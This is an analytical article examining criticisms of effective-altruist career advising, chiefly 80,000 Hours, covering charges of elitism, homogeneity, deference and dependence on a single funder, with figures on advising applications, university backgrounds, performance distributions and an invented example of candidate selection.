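# Criticisms of effective-altruist career advising: elitism, homogeneity and dependence on one funder

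## What is effective-altruist career advising, and what do its critics object to?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and to act on the answer. They usually compare problems by how many individuals each one affects and how badly, how little attention it already gets, and how much further work on it would help. In *Choosing a Career to Tackle the World's Biggest Problems*, a 2017 interview published by Conn, Rob Wiblin of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours gave the usual reasoning: money helps people more in poor countries than in rich ones, farm animals get very little help, and most of the people whom anyone could help have not been born yet, so preventing a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers may matter more than helping either group. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could cause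 such a catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours now promotes AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from AI, more than any other cause.

Effective-altruist career advising steers people towards particular work through published guides, podcasts, job boards, one-on-one calls and candidate referrals. Several organisations with roots in effective altruism (EA) do some of this. Most are small. High Impact Professionals (HIP), for example, ran its 2025 programmes with a core team equivalent to 1.6 full-time staff. 80,000 Hours is more than twenty times that size, and most of the criticism is about it.

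### Origins and premise

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011 and called it High Impact Careers for about a year, according to the EA Forum's page on the organisation. It began in Oxford on very little money, and Todd recalled in a 2022 interview for 80,000 Hours that the staff worked from a library canteen for some months before moving into a tiny room behind an estate agent's. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its premise is that a career is most people's largest resource for doing good, that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, and that people should therefore research the choice with some care.

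80,000 Hours credits MacAskill's paper *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* with inspiring its name, and the idea of replaceability still shapes how the organisation counts its successes. On this view, a person's impact is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. If a hospital would have hired an equally good doctor anyway, the doctor who gets the post has added less than the number of patients treated would suggest. In his 2026 book, also called *80,000 Hours*, Todd calculates that a typical American graduate who gives 10% of a $77,000 salary to a malaria charity will save about 20 times as many lives as someone who works full-time as a doctor, the Hindustan Times reported in *Why traditional career advice is failing Gen Z*.

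Such reasoning led the organisation in its early years to stress "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate. From around 2015 it shifted its emphasis to direct work in research, advocacy and policy. Since 2016 it has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem.

### What the programmes do

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported costs of $10.38 million and about 37 full-time-equivalent staff for 2024, up from $3.15 million and about 15 staff in 2020. By early 2026 it had 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update*, though this figure was counted differently. The review is the best single source on the organisation's size, but it is a self-assessment, and 80,000 Hours concedes that brevity has left it "more positively framed than it otherwise would be".

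Three of the six programmes mainly provide information. The website, which had 6.6 million visits in 2024, has the career guide, profiles of global problems and reviews of particular careers. The podcast team released 45 long interviews that year, which people played for about 375,000 hours. A video team started in 2025, and its first long film, about a scenario of rapid AI progress called *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views when the review came out.

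The other three programmes put people into jobs. The job board lists about 5,000 vacancies a year. Staff know of 142 people who got a position or other opportunity through it in 2024, and think they may be missing up to two-thirds of the total. Advisers hold around 1,400 one-on-one calls a year, and far more people apply than are accepted. On a call, the adviser discusses the person's plans and uncertainties, and may recommend openings or introduce them to someone in the field.

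Headhunting, formerly called "sourcing", is the 80,000 Hours programme that outsiders know least about, and it matters a good deal to the criticisms. A hiring manager at an AI safety or governance organisation describes a role, and 80,000 Hours sends back a list of promising people from its network, without pitching the job to them or assessing them. The programme began in 2018 and was paused in January 2021 because early data suggested that advising did more good for the money. 80,000 Hours restarted it in 2023, partly because staff had come to expect powerful AI sooner and wanted programmes that produce results quickly. In 2024 the team ran 129 searches and sent 3,960 names, roughly 30 per search. In 2025 it built a system in which a language model drafts the list and a person checks it, which cut the human work from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. By the end of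 that year it had shifted its effort back towards searches that people run with AI help, because it believed that a few excellent lists for top organisations were more valuable than many good ones.

The review credits 24 of the 491 searches since the restart, or about one in twenty, with a placement in which the search made some difference. To account for replaceability, this count is meant to leave out hires that the employer would have made anyway. It will also miss placements that nobody reported.

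### Its place in the movement

In the 2024 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the effective altruism movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for their getting involved, more than named anything else. Some 34% named it as one of the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second only to personal connections. The sample was fairly large, with roughly 1,850 respondents behind the survey's results on causes, according to Pedersen, Moss and Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

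The 59% may be too high, because 80,000 Hours helped to publicise the survey and its readers may have answered in disproportionate numbers. When the researchers excluded respondents whom 80,000 Hours had referred, the share fell to about 53%, but the organisation still ranked first.

A larger limit is that these percentages cover only effective altruists. A machine-learning researcher who came to AI safety through a university laboratory, or a civil servant whose department moved her to AI policy, has no particular reason to fill in an EA survey. Many people in AI safety did come through the movement, but the survey cannot show how many did not, so it cannot show how much of the field 80,000 Hours has shaped. Claims that the organisation is the gatekeeper to AI safety as a whole need other evidence.

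### The turn to AGI in 2025

80,000 Hours already ranked AI first before March 2025, but it also published advice on global health, nuclear war, animal welfare and much else. That month it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), that it would put its proactive effort solely into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

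The organisation gave three reasons. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, though far from guaranteed. It thought people could still influence the outcome before governments and companies settled the laws and norms. And it thought it could help more people do so. In practice, it would do little or no research into careers unconnected with AI. It would keep old articles online but promote them less, and it would keep listing other roles on its job board but with a higher bar.

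In the announcement, 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet that might fail and accepted that other causes would get less attention as a result. It pointed readers to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers for the advice it would no longer develop. It said its values had not changed and it still wanted to do the most good, whatever the cause, but it now thought that most of the very best options involved AI.

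In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described young newcomer called the shift to AI potentially justified but was wary of the "lack of transparency and input". Another critic on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, worried that people who focus on one way of doing good may stop asking whether it is still the best one. Arden Koehler, 80,000 Hours' web director, replied that she saw "some concerning signs" of this, though she had also met AI safety people who did question the prevailing views. The pivot also made the older complaints more serious, because an adviser that concentrates on AI safety makes all its errors in one field instead of spreading them over many.

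### Independence from a parent, and a large donor

80,000 Hours also finished separating from its parent organisation, the Effective Ventures Foundation, on 1 April 2025. It now consists of a registered charity, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, which takes in donations and owns the intellectual property, and a non-profit company, 80,000 Hours Limited, which runs the programmes. Each has its own board, and one person sits on both. A member of staff explained that there are two bodies because some of the work, such as advising someone considering a job at a for-profit company, falls outside what the UK charity regulator considers clearly charitable, while donations to a non-charity are taxed less favourably.

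The organisation expected the split to bring more legal, financial and reputational independence. The split did not change who its main donor was.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it began working on AI safety in 2015 and that it has helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes.

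It is also the only donor in the top bracket, over £20 million, of the list that 80,000 Hours publishes as *Our donors*.

### The four charges

Critics who call the advice elitist say that it is written for graduates of a few highly selective universities, and that advisers favour the same graduates when choosing whom to help personally. 80,000 Hours has sometimes invited this criticism by how it describes itself. In the company directory of Y Combinator, a start-up investor whose programme it joined in 2015, it calls itself a guide for "talented graduates". Its recent writing addresses a broader public, including event planners, marketers and office managers in *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*.

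Critics who object to homogeneity say that AI safety has filled up with people who resemble one another, either demographically or intellectually, in their assumptions, methods and conclusions. A group can be alike in one of these ways but not the other, and critics do not always say which they mean.

Critics who object to *deference* say that people adopt a ranking of problems, or a whole career plan, because someone they consider more expert holds it, without working through the reasons themselves. An adviser who publishes such a ranking makes this easy, even if the adviser also urges readers to think for themselves.

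An organisation depends on a funder if it could not stay at its present size without that donor. Critics say this is true of much of the field. They also complain of a conflict of interest, because the donor that funds the adviser also funds many of the employers the adviser sends people to.

Another objection is to the ethics behind the advice. The Hindustan Times piece, which is otherwise warm about Todd's book, complains that a focus on maximising the good implies that only one choice is ever truly right, and that judging every action this way could drive anyone mad. This objection is independent of whether 80,000 Hours recruits fairly.

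### How the charges fit together

Each charge can stand alone, but they have more force when critics combine them into a feedback loop. Advisers and employers select people from a narrow group who share views about which risks matter and what would reduce them. Grantmakers with the same views fund work that fits them. The organisations they fund then advertise posts and ask for candidates, and the advisers send them more people from the same group. Deference strengthens the loop, since a newcomer who has adopted someone else's conclusion cannot serve as an independent check on it.

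In a November 2026 podcast episode, *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to leave other causes for AI safety, including listeners already doing work she considered important, and to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She drew on the views of Claire Zabel, who leads a part of Coefficient Giving's work, to explain what most needs doing, and then named organisations where listeners might do it. She told them that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of those organisations. The arrangement that critics describe therefore does exist, and in this case the adviser disclosed it. But this doesn't show that the arrangement makes the advice worse. Zabel may be right about what the field lacks, and a grantmaker is reasonably well placed to know.

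Each link in the loop can hold or fail separately. Selection shapes belief only if the people selected think alike. Graduates of the same university can disagree about almost everything, and people from very different backgrounds may all have learned the subject from one website. It is also unclear whether public advice narrows the intake. In the EA Survey, 65% of respondents who were not White said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, compared with 58% of White respondents, which is some evidence that a free website reaches people whom personal networks miss. Belief shapes funding only to the extent that the money comes from people who share the belief and use it to choose between proposals. A grantmaker can choose to fund dissent, and governments and companies have their own budgets.

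How much the loop amplifies bias depends on how strong its links are. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links (selection to belief, belief to funding, funding to selection) passes on half of the bias it receives. The first turn of the loop then returns an eighth of the original bias, the next turn returns an eighth of that, and the total settles at about one-seventh more than the original bias. For bias to grow without limit, the links together would have to return at least as much as they received. Critics who call the system self-reinforcing often assume something close to this, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

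The few figures on the link from funding back to selection all come from 80,000 Hours itself. It surveyed 91 employers about its job board, and among the 45 that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates had come through the board. In a recruitment notice of August 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that roughly half of the people eventually hired for roles it searches for were never in its database. 80,000 Hours has a large share of a field's hiring for a single organisation, but most of the top candidates in the survey came by some other route, and the figures do not show how many of them came through other parts of the same movement.

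## Who is the advice aimed at, and who gets through?

Elitism should be the easiest of the four charges to check, because someone with the records could count who applies for advice, who gets it and where they studied. 80,000 Hours publishes yearly totals of applications and calls, but its 2025 review does not break them down by university, age or country. The remaining evidence is less direct. It consists of what the organisation has said about whom it wants to reach, and surveys of groups that overlap with its advisees to an unknown extent.

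### The stated audience

In 80,000 Hours' *Coaching Applications Analysis*, an undated tally of about 90 early applicants, nearly half were between 20 and 24 and only three were 35 or over. A quarter of those who said how they had heard of the organisation named its groups at Cambridge, Oxford or Harvard.

For some years, 80,000 Hours was open about wanting an elite audience. In its December 2016 annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) said it served "talented graduates in their twenties" and hoped its marketing would reach most of its target audience "at top universities". This is a very plain statement of whom it was aiming at, though it is now ten years old.

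In early 2020, 80,000 Hours said at least half its effort would go to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might have a 5% or better chance of succeeding in one of its "priority paths", the short list of careers it thought most valuable. About 30% would go to other ways of working on its priority problems, and the remaining 20% to a wider range of roles. Almost everyone who got one-on-one advice would come from the first group.

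It also listed the people it expected to serve badly, so that other organisations could step in. The list included teenagers, people over 35 (especially those over 40), and anyone who wanted materials in languages other than English or advice about working in non-English-speaking countries. The organisation did not plan to do much for careers in global health or factory farming, or for people who could make a valuable career change far from its priority paths.

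Some readers had worried that the advice was really aimed at people who had attended one of the world's top 20 universities. 80,000 Hours replied that its AI policy path included junior government jobs, which many people get without such a degree, and that about half the staff of effective-altruist organisations had not attended a top-20 university. A famous degree therefore isn't a requirement. But the reply implies that roughly half the staff did attend one of these universities, compared with a tiny share of the world's graduates, so it does little to rebut the criticism that the field favours people with such degrees.

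Since 2020 the advice has been aimed at a wider range of ages and a narrower range of causes. On its advising page, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, 80,000 Hours said in September 2026 that it speaks to mid- and late-career people and that employers often ask it for people with significant experience. Expectations about AI are probably part of the reason for the wider age range, since a 45-year-old civil servant is more likely than a first-year undergraduate to be useful within a year. In a 2023 question-and-answer session, *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, Koehler said that confidence in very short timelines to transformative AI would suggest focusing on older audiences.

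The head of the 80,000 Hours advising team wrote in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that advisers would still talk to people considering any of the organisation's top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants not primarily interested in AI. Another commenter there told group organisers to recommend the calls only to people who already leaned towards AI work or might suit it. The geographic focus has changed less; in 2025, the organisation planned to reach more Chinese students, but only those in English-speaking countries.

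80,000 Hours now says that applicants for an advising call should make social impact a main career goal, approach it analytically, already know the basic ideas, and want to work on the organisation's "pressing problems", especially AI. They should also have "the ability to excel in a challenging career". None of these criteria mentions a university, but a degree could easily matter for the last one, because reviewers have to judge ability from a short form and the name of a university is an easy indicator to use.

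### Applications and calls

The advising figures in the 2025 review from 80,000 Hours run from 2020 to 2024. The last column is simple division.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

Applications grew tenfold between 2020 and 2024, while calls grew less than fivefold. Advisers held about a thousand more calls in 2024, but an application was less than half as likely to lead to a call.

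80,000 Hours itself caused much of the growth in applications. It spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025, and it shortened the application form, which now takes about ten minutes. Advising capacity is harder to expand. Full-time advisers said in the 2023 session that they each held about 400 calls a year, because each advisee took about two and a quarter hours, including preparation, introductions and follow-up emails.

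The 2020 rate of 31 calls per 100 applications should not be treated as normal. In 2018, 80,000 Hours received 3,800 sign-ups to its advising wait list without promoting it and advised 217 people, about 6 for every 100 sign-ups. The table omits this ratio because joining a wait list is not the same as applying, but the ratio still suggests that getting a call was hard well before the recent boom. In early 2020, 80,000 Hours said it could speak to only about 20% of applicants, well below the rate for the full year.

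The ratio is also only a rough acceptance rate. The number of calls overstates how many applicants got through, because some people have more than one call and advisers have started offering calls to promising people who never applied. Rejected applicants can reapply after six months, so some people are counted more than once in the number of applications. An application in December may lead to a call in the next year's figures, and some successful applicants presumably never book a call.

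These errors partly cancel. If a tenth of the 2024 calls were repeats or came from outreach, the ratio would drop from 14 to under 13. If a fifth of the applications came from people applying for a second time that year, it would rise to about 17. Neither correction brings the ratio close to the 2020 figure. The applicants also changed, which is harder to correct for. An advertising campaign brings in many people with only a passing interest, so the odds for a well-prepared applicant may have fallen by much less than half. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided that its adverts were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough and cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

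In the same review, 80,000 Hours said that raising its bar for applicants had reduced the number of calls by about 20%, but that it expected to maintain around 1,400 calls that year. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the new outreach made up the difference. In its half-year update, 80,000 Hours gave a target of roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, with four advisers, or 1,200 a year at that rate.

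By September 2026 an automated system was handling the first review of applications. 80,000 Hours developed the system's criteria from over 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand. Where the organisation is highly confident that the system's decisions match those of staff, they can take effect without anyone looking at the application. Staff periodically check that the decisions still match their own and that the system treats people fairly. But if the system's decisions match those of staff, they will reflect any biases staff have, and checking for a match won't reveal those biases.

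So the process is selective, but the totals don't show whether it favours elite universities. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of whom went to elite universities, and 140 get a call. If advisers accept 28 of the 200 and 112 of the other 800, the acceptance rate is 14% for each group. If they accept 56 and 84 instead, the rates are 28% and 10.5%, so an elite applicant is more than two and a half times as likely to get a call. The overall rate is 14% in both cases. Even the second result wouldn't prove that reviewers care about the university's name, since graduates of elite universities might also have more of the relevant experience.

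Rejection probably harms some applicants more than others, too. One participant in the 2023 session complained that 80,000 Hours keeps asking people to apply and then turns many of them away, and called the preferences this reveals "pretty cutting". An adviser replied that 80,000 Hours had once rejected them as well, and that reviewers make mistakes. Another said people could get much of the benefit of a call by reading the career guide, spending an hour on a reflection template and sending the result to someone they trust. This is sensible advice, but it works best for people who already know someone in the field, and people who don't would benefit most from the introductions an adviser can make.

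### Where people studied

In the 2024 EA Survey, 1,652 of the 2,078 respondents named at least one university they had attended. Nearly 30% of these had attended a university ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common, at 4.7%, followed by Cambridge at 3.5% and Harvard at 2.4%. These figures describe effective altruists in general, not specifically the people who apply for career advice.

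A more select group looks quite different. In 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people doing or considering work on risks to the long-term future, including risks from AI. Of these, 61% had studied, at undergraduate or graduate level, at one of 15 leading universities, chosen by averaging the QS and Times Higher Education world rankings. Including the University of California, Berkeley, would have raised the figure to 66%.

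Of the people Open Philanthropy surveyed, 44% had done their undergraduate degrees at a university on the list. That was about three times the share among effective altruists who answered the 2019 EA Survey (approximately 15%), the closest comparison Open Philanthropy could find.

This is the strongest number critics have, but it comes from a selected sample. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, of whom 217 responded. Well-connected advisers in each field had recommended people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable, and an Open Philanthropy staff member adjusted the list. The organisation warned that it had probably missed many people whom neither it nor its advisers happened to know. The 61% therefore applies to the people whom a major funder and its contacts thought promising in 2020, and is not an estimate for everyone working on AI safety, then or now.

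This result has at least two possible explanations, which the survey can't distinguish. The most capable people may come disproportionately from these universities, or well-networked advisers may mostly know, and be impressed by, people with backgrounds like their own.

Open Philanthropy gave each respondent a numerical weight for the expected value of their career. Weighting the results by these numbers left the 61% roughly unchanged, so the respondents Open Philanthropy rated most highly were not noticeably more likely to have elite degrees. This is weak evidence against the idea that the funder was simply scoring people by their university, though everyone in the group had already passed one round of selection, which tends to hide such patterns.

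Some of the 61% may also have gone to an elite university because they were interested in the field, rather than succeeding in the field because they went to one. Open Philanthropy noted that Oxford's popularity for graduate study was probably due in part to two research institutes there, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on these questions. Someone who went from an ordinary university to Oxford to study AI risk counts toward the 61% but not the 44%, so the 44% better indicates where people started.

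The clearest documented preference for elite universities comes from another organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups across the movement. In 2021 CEA said it gave extra help to 19 "focus" university groups, and it named 16 universities: Harvard, Swarthmore, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Cambridge, Georgetown, Stanford, Hong Kong University, Yale, Princeton, MIT, Caltech, Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and Penn. It chose them mainly for their record of producing highly influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to rankings, the region's growing influence and the quality of the group and its leader.

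All groups could still get online resources, event funding and calls with staff from CEA, while the focus groups also got extra calls and early access to pilot programmes. CEA was supporting effective altruism groups, which are different from AI safety student groups, so its list shouldn't be used as a map of the latter.

80,000 Hours says it is much more likely to accept people who have engaged with its material before applying. This policy could lead students from elite universities to dominate advising even if no reviewer favours them. Students at a university with a well-supported effective-altruism group have more chances to hear the ideas, debate them and learn what a good application looks like, so an impartial reviewer would accept more of them. This is an inference, which 80,000 Hours could test by comparing acceptance rates for applicants from elite and other universities who had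 read a similar amount of its material.

Training programmes also select who enters the field. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now "nearly as competitive as Harvard's". The article gives no percentage. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

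The comparison with Harvard is about how many people get in, so it would hold whatever universities the fellows had attended. In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS (2026) said it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", welcomed technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, and encouraged applications from people in fields such as national security and nuclear policy. This shows what MATS intends, but checking whether it succeeds would require data on the backgrounds of both its fellows and the people it rejected.

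### The wider appeal of 2026

By late 2026, 80,000 Hours was addressing almost anyone who could help. In her podcast appeal, Rodriguez said that AI safety organisations doing great work couldn't grow fast enough because they couldn't find the right people. One of her examples was a woman with about 15 years' experience running operations at an education company. In its advice on changing careers, 80,000 Hours described a former critical care nurse who had moved into an AI-related job. The writer of that advice had previously written and edited work on religion and medieval history.

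Rodriguez warned listeners that they might apply and hear nothing back. She said that employers want people who already understand the field, and that her colleagues who advise career changers reasonably often see many of them drop out once they realize how much work it takes. She argued that trying was still worthwhile because the stakes are so high, which makes success more valuable but no more likely.

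Access to advice, at least, has clearly widened. She told listeners to start with the organisation's AI advisor, a chatbot that anyone can use without applying. Addison, Luca and Cheng (2026), in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, quoted a user who was glad to have it after being turned down by the human advisers. They reported an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 from 911 responses, almost the same as the 6.03 for human calls in 2024. But the chatbot asks for a rating after its fourth message, so the average excludes people who gave up earlier, and it may reflect a pleasant first conversation rather than useful career advice. Addison and colleagues also said they had seen the chatbot make poorly calibrated statements, and recommended checking its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

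The number of places may not have kept up, although some programmes have grown. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in *Summer 2026*, its largest programme to date. The 80,000 Hours job board listed three times as many vacancies in 2024 as in 2020, but total clicks on vacancies rose more than sixfold, which took the average from about 80 clicks per vacancy to about 175. Interest therefore seems to have grown faster than openings, though a click shows much less commitment than an application and the board also covers other causes. Employers whom 80,000 Hours surveyed about the board also reported getting more low-quality candidates from it than the year before, though they were as satisfied with it as in 2024.

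Organisations can have too many applicants and still lack the people they need. If they need experienced managers and researchers who can work without supervision, a thousand enthusiastic beginners won't fill those jobs and may make the good candidates harder to find. On this view, appealing to people with long careers behind them makes more sense than appealing to everyone, as long as employers recognise experience from outside the field.

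The chatbot may help a little with that. Addison and colleagues said users can choose to add what they tell it to the headhunting database, which staff sometimes search for people to fill unadvertised jobs. For someone who has no contacts in AI safety and couldn't get a call, this could be more useful than the advice. But a bigger database doesn't create jobs, and in 2025 80,000 Hours said its headhunting was already "primarily constrained by the number of impactful roles".

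## Is it reasonable to concentrate on a few outstanding candidates?

A respectable argument for favouring a few candidates starts from the claim that a small share of people will do most of the good. Advisers have time for only a minority of those who ask, so they should look for that small share. They can't study every applicant closely, but a degree from a selective university is evidence of ability that is easy to check, because an admissions office has already assessed the applicant. Graduates of such universities also tend to know influential people, which helps them reach posts where one person can change a great deal. On this view, an adviser who wants to do the most good should spend most calls on these graduates.

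The EA Forum post *EA is elitist. Should it stay that way?* presents concentrating on a few candidates as ordinary prioritisation, on the grounds that people can save many more lives if they choose carefully where to put their money and effort. Given how many people apply, it is easy to accept that advisers' time is scarce. The other steps in the argument need evidence, and some have much more of it than others.

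### Do a few people do most of the good?

A distribution is "heavy-tailed" when a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 research review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, found that the top 1% of performers produce from 4% to over 80% of the total, depending on the field and on what researchers count. Among companies funded by Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the market value. Among cooks and mail carriers, the top 1% produce 3% to 3.7% of the output, so hiring the best mail carrier would improve a postal service only slightly.

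These figures describe past results, but an adviser has to choose candidates before their results are known. Lottery winnings, for example, are very heavy-tailed, but nobody can predict who will win. Daniel and Todd found that the best evidence of predictable differences comes from science, where past citations predict future citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later success in mathematics.

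For other fields they relied more on reasoning about what produces good performance. If success depends on several abilities multiplied together, small advantages compound. If a project has ten steps that must all go right, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the project about 60% of the time, while someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about 35% of the time. If the abilities add together instead, the gap stays small.

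Daniel and Todd's best guess was that predictable differences are heavy-tailed in much complex work whose output can grow almost without limit. They called this debatable and said the review had left them "a little less confident". In a shorter summary, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd added that someone unsure whether a distribution has a thin or a heavy tail should guess heavy, because a mixture of the two has a heavy tail. This is correct, but the mixture's tail gets thinner as the heavy-tailed possibility becomes less likely, so the argument alone can't make up for weak evidence of a heavy tail.

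Several commenters on the review objected that outcomes exaggerate differences between people. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, although its author may be nearly as good as the best textbook's author. Citations work similarly. If a funder backs the second-best researcher on a problem, the work is probably not much worse, and the best researcher can still use it. Daniel and Todd largely accepted this objection. It matters a lot here because an adviser trying to prevent a catastrophe wants useful work to exist, regardless of who gets the credit.

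The answer depends on the kind of work. Pinsent (2023), in *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, asked why the movement would filter for the top 0.1% of people when it could have the top 1%. One reply was that some problems can be solved only with rare insights, which the very best people are far more likely to have, while others can be solved with enough normal science. Another was that in mass outreach, twice as many staff do about twice as much, but doubling salaries to attract better staff doesn't have that effect. AI safety includes both kinds of work, since it needs people who can run payroll as well as new ideas about how to control systems more capable than their makers.

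The heavy-tail argument also fits poorly with filtering candidates by famous degrees, which it is supposed to justify. *My notes on searching for outliers*, which draws on an article by Ben Kuhn, advises looking at many candidates and selecting those who are "maybe amazing" when the distribution is heavy-tailed. When the tail is light, "probably good" is the better test. A famous degree is mostly a sign that someone is probably good. Todd himself concluded that employers should invest heavily in advertising and selection, which supports searching widely and assessing people carefully.

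### What a university's name predicts

The closest evidence on whether prestige predicts performance comes from studies of professors. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) followed 2,453 professors at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They paired professors who were alike in age, gender and subfield and worked at similarly prestigious universities, but whose doctorates differed in prestige. In the first five years of the job, the professor with the more prestigious doctorate published more in 52% of 359 pairs, about what chance would produce. Professors with the more prestigious doctorate did receive more citations than their counterparts, by an average of 301.

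Way and colleagues then paired people with similar training and early records who had taken jobs at different universities. The one at the more prestigious university published about five more papers over the five years. On this evidence, where people work affects their output more than where they trained.

The study is of limited use to advisers because everyone in the sample had already won a faculty job. If hiring committees demand more from candidates with doctorates from little-known universities, those who get through will be unusually good, and a difference that exists among graduates in general will disappear among professors. Advisers mostly see people who haven't been through that selection. The study also covers doctorates, so it provides no direct evidence about someone with a bachelor's degree from Harvard.

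*Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises 2022 work by Zhang and colleagues, who attributed the higher productivity of researchers at elite American universities largely to their better access to funded doctoral students and postdocs. But in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, Yan and Ni (2026) examined 11,535 professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020 and found that moving to a more prestigious university brought no sustained gain in papers or citations. On average, the professors stayed within about 5% of the output that their earlier record predicted.

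These results are in some tension. Way and colleagues studied people starting their first faculty jobs, while Yan and Ni studied people moving from one faculty job to another, so a good environment may matter most at the start. Yan and Ni suggest that prestige may serve mainly to sort people. Their finding supports the view that individuals differ in lasting ways, as does *The European research elite* (2025), which found that, across 11 countries, characteristics of institutions did little to explain who became a top-performing academic. But lasting differences between people show up in their work, so once an adviser can see someone's earlier work, none of these studies gives much reason to also consider where they got their degree.

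Two people who wrote an EA Forum essay about elitism thought it made sense to favour elite backgrounds for senior posts but not for junior ones. A commenter who had not gone to an elite university thought they had this backwards, because older candidates have had more time to prove themselves. The commenter seems right about the evidence, since a 21-year-old usually has no earlier work to look at. But this also means that prestige will count most for the youngest applicants, who have had the least chance to make up for a bad start.

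In the same discussion, a manager at Rethink Priorities, an effective-altruist research organisation that had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for over 50 positions, said that elite backgrounds did not seem to correlate with doing well on its test tasks or getting hired. A surprised colleague asked whether anyone had analysed the data. Nobody had, because the organisation did not collect applicants' universities. The manager then found that 13 of 41 research and executive staff had attended a top-25 university, as had 5 of the 12 who managed people. He conceded that this might undercut his point, but without the same figures for applicants, the count neither supports nor refutes it.

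### Access to influential posts

The claim that elite graduates reach influential posts more often has better support. A 2022 study by Wapman and colleagues, described in the blog post *Does your PhD's pedigree decide your career more than your papers do?* (2026), found that about 80% of 238,676 American professors had trained at about 20% of universities. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* reports an earlier study in which a quarter of institutions produced between 71% and 86% of tenure-track professors in computer science, business and history. Computer scientists at top-ranked departments are also much more central in the co-authorship network, according to *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025). Someone who wants to spread an idea through computer science would do well to start there, but according to the same paper,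 this structure may lead the field to undervalue good ideas from elsewhere.

In 2020, 80,000 Hours published *Anonymous contributors answer*, a set of criticisms of itself by people whose work it admired. One contributor wanted it to pursue influence much harder, and proposed ten full-time staff, each organising ten of the most influential American campuses. The next generation of politicians and philanthropists would then understand effective altruism and know what to say if they met a billionaire.

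Existing institutions do reward pedigree, and an adviser trying to place people in a ministry or a university has to take that into account. This is a weaker reason to favour elite graduates when the employers are small AI safety organisations that take suggestions from the adviser. If the adviser prefers elite graduates because they get the jobs, and these employers meet mostly elite graduates because of the adviser, then the adviser's preference helps create the hiring advantage used to justify it.

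### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for advice, that 100 of them attended elite universities, and that 10% of those 100 would become outstanding contributors, compared with 2% of the other 900. Of the 28 future outstanding contributors, 10 would have elite degrees and 18 would not. These numbers are invented, and they are favorable to filtering applicants by university, since an elite graduate in this example is five times as likely to be outstanding.

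The adviser has time for 100 calls. Choosing at random would reach about 3 of the 28. Calling only the elite graduates would reach 10 but miss the other 18. Both sides of the elitism debate can therefore cite this example, because the degree is useful evidence but most of the best people don't have it.

An academic who had taught effective altruism to about 80 students at a large American state university guessed, in reply to Pinsent, that only three to five of them could compete for research jobs in the movement. The academic put the difference down mostly to intelligence, and Pinsent asked whether this confused intelligence with an aptitude for the movement's own ideas. But the academic also thought that effective altruists underestimate how many bright people are at ordinary institutions. The University of Texas at Austin has about 41,000 undergraduates and Harvard about 7,000. At the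 example's rates of 2% and 10%, Texas would have 820 future outstanding contributors and Harvard 700.

Suppose applicants also do a short piece of relevant work, and 80% of the outstanding people and 10% of everyone else pass, whatever their university. About 120 people pass, 22 of them outstanding.

| How the adviser allocates 100 calls | Outstanding people reached | Outstanding people missed |
|---|---|---|
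| At random | 3 | 25 |
| To elite graduates only | 10 | 18 |
| At random among those who pass the test | 19 | 9 |
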